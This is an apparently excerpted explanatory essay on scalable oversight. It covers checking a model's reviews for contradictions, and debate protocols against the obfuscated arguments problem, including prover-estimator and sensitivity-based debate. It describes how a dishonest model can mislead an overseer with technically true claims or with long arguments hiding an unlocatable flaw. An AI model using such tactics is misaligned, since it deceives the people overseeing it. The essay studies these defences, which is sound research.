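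The checker can do more with verbs such as "know" and "discover", which imply that what follows is true. If the model writes "the auditor discovered that the Leeds valve supplier has never had an inspection", it is also claiming that the supplier has never had one. The checker can extract that claim, replace the supplier's name with "vendor 4471" and compare it with everything else about that vendor.

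Linking software may also treat somebody's opinion as an alias. Zhukova and colleagues' new labels link "Kim Jong Un" with "a Rocket Man" because Donald Trump called him that, which is useful for research on slanted reporting. But a register built with software trained on such labels might list "a death trap" as a name for Larkfield because one angry customer called it that.

Reported beliefs also allow a model to suggest something without asserting it. A review that says only that the auditor thinks Larkfield is safe doesn't commit the model to any view of Larkfield. The simplest fix is to ask the model whether vendor 4471 is safe. Its answer is then about the vendor itself, so the checker can compare it in the usual way.

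### The rest of the sentence

Even when the company's name is fixed, the rest of the sentence can still vary. "Vendor 4471 passed an inspection of its factory on 14 March" conflicts with "vendor 4471's only factory was closed until April" only if inspectors don't visit closed factories. The checker needs that background fact to detect the conflict, and no register of companies will contain it.

The register can cover some of what remains. An inspection can be registered as an entity, so "the March inspection" and "the regulator's spring visit" can share an identifier. Software can convert dates to one format. An agreed list of outcomes, such as passed, failed and not inspected, would remove many differences in wording. But somebody still has to write down which outcomes exclude each other, much as Zhyrko and colleagues had to state in advance that a deadline and the last date for bringing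 a claim were the same.

In the earlier calculation with invented figures, perfect linking raised the share of contradictions found from 28% to 81%. The other 19% were missed because of mistakes in extraction, pairing and judging, which better company names would only partly reduce.

A model can also mislead without contradicting itself. "Vendor 4471 has passed every inspection it has had" is technically true of a company that has never been inspected. Barnes and Christiano saw the same tactic in their debates, where a misleading argument could consist entirely of correct claims, leaving the honest debater no false claim to attack. They added a question to each round about which side's answer the claims supported, so that the honest debater could dispute the implication. An overseer could similarly ask whether a reader of the review should conclude that vendor 4471 has been inspected.

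### Consistent and wrong

Better naming can't help if the model consistently claims that vendor 4471 passed an inspection that never took place. The overseer needs outside evidence or an opponent that can expose the false claim. Debate is meant to provide one, but Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

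Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater shows that it isn't prime with a standard test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false. But an honest debater who could tell which one was false for any X could use that ability to find the factors, which the example assumes is too hard.

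Barnes and Christiano didn't think this argument would fool a judge, who could see that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied. Honest arguments on those questions were also long and fragile. Two that they had expanded less than halfway already had about 30 steps each, and the largest disagreement about a final step was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step.

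The two situations look alike to the judge. In both, one debater says the argument is probably sound, the other says it contains a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step that anyone checks turns out to be correct. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking 20 at random will find it only 2% of the time.

Cross-examination forces a debater to stick to one meaning, but it doesn't stop obfuscated arguments, which can use every word consistently. The proof that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with the computing power they have.

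### Later attempts to deal with hidden flaws

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. The judge then needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is, and the honest debater does little more work than it would need to solve the task alone. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can follow may be far too long for an AI to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

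Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead changed who has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If the prover has hidden a mistake that neither side can locate, it can't reliably tell which probabilities are wrong, so its guesses are no better than chance and on average it gains almost nothing by lying.

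This works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Ten independent steps that are each 95% likely are all true about 60% of the time, but at 90% each, the figure is 35%. The protocol would reject such an argument even if it were correct, unless the prover could find a more stable one. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version of the paper to fix an error in the main theorem caused by a mistaken definition of stability.

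Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the protocol, Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that it didn't solve her original examples. She argued that a judge could already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that the hard part was accepting the honest ones, and any proof that needs all its steps to be correct fails the stability condition. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't much change people's view of the problem. This matters in practice because *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is safe, requires a protocol without obfuscated arguments and relies on prover-estimator debate.

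The first attempt to train models this way went badly. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested models with one to eight billion parameters on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the main experiment, and the prover barely changed from its starting point. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and say small models aren't the only cause. That seems too strong, since their provers often couldn't divide a claim into related parts at all. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, so the result is little evidence of whether the protocol would catch them.

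The latest protocol lets the opponent object to fragile arguments directly. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate it with a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose a debater says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones the debater has misdescribed, so an opponent who picks a supposedly supporting paper at random has a chance of at least

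(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

of picking one of these. If the debater instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false report could decide the matter, and the opponent might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, the opponent can point out that the argument is this sensitive, and the debater loses.

When claims rest on further claims, the chances at each level multiply. If the chance is one in four at each of five levels, a single run has at least a 1 in 1,024 (1/4⁵) chance of finding a false claim at the bottom. About 3,070 runs would give a 95% chance of finding one. That is a lot of runs, but if every claim rested on 99 others, checking everything would mean reading about 9.5 billion claims.

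This guarantee applies to each question, whereas the prover-estimator result holds on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the opponent does. But the protocol covers the same class of arguments as before, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on them if it can use human judgement only by asking for answers. If all 99 steps of an argument have to be true, checking one at random has only a 1-in-99 chance of finding a single false step, and the debater would again lose for being too sensitive. Neither protocol protects against a mistake that the human judges share. When a reader raised that objection to the prover-estimator protocol, Irving called it a big issue.

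Stable arguments usually need several independent pieces of evidence, and better naming does help an overseer check that the evidence is independent. Suppose that six of nine records support the claim that vendor 4471 is safe, and that a majority is enough. If three of the six are copies of a single certificate, filed under "Larkfield", "the Leeds supplier" and "4471", then one forgery is enough to overturn the claim, even though it appears able to survive one bad record. An overseer who gives the certificate one identifier can see this before the debate begins.
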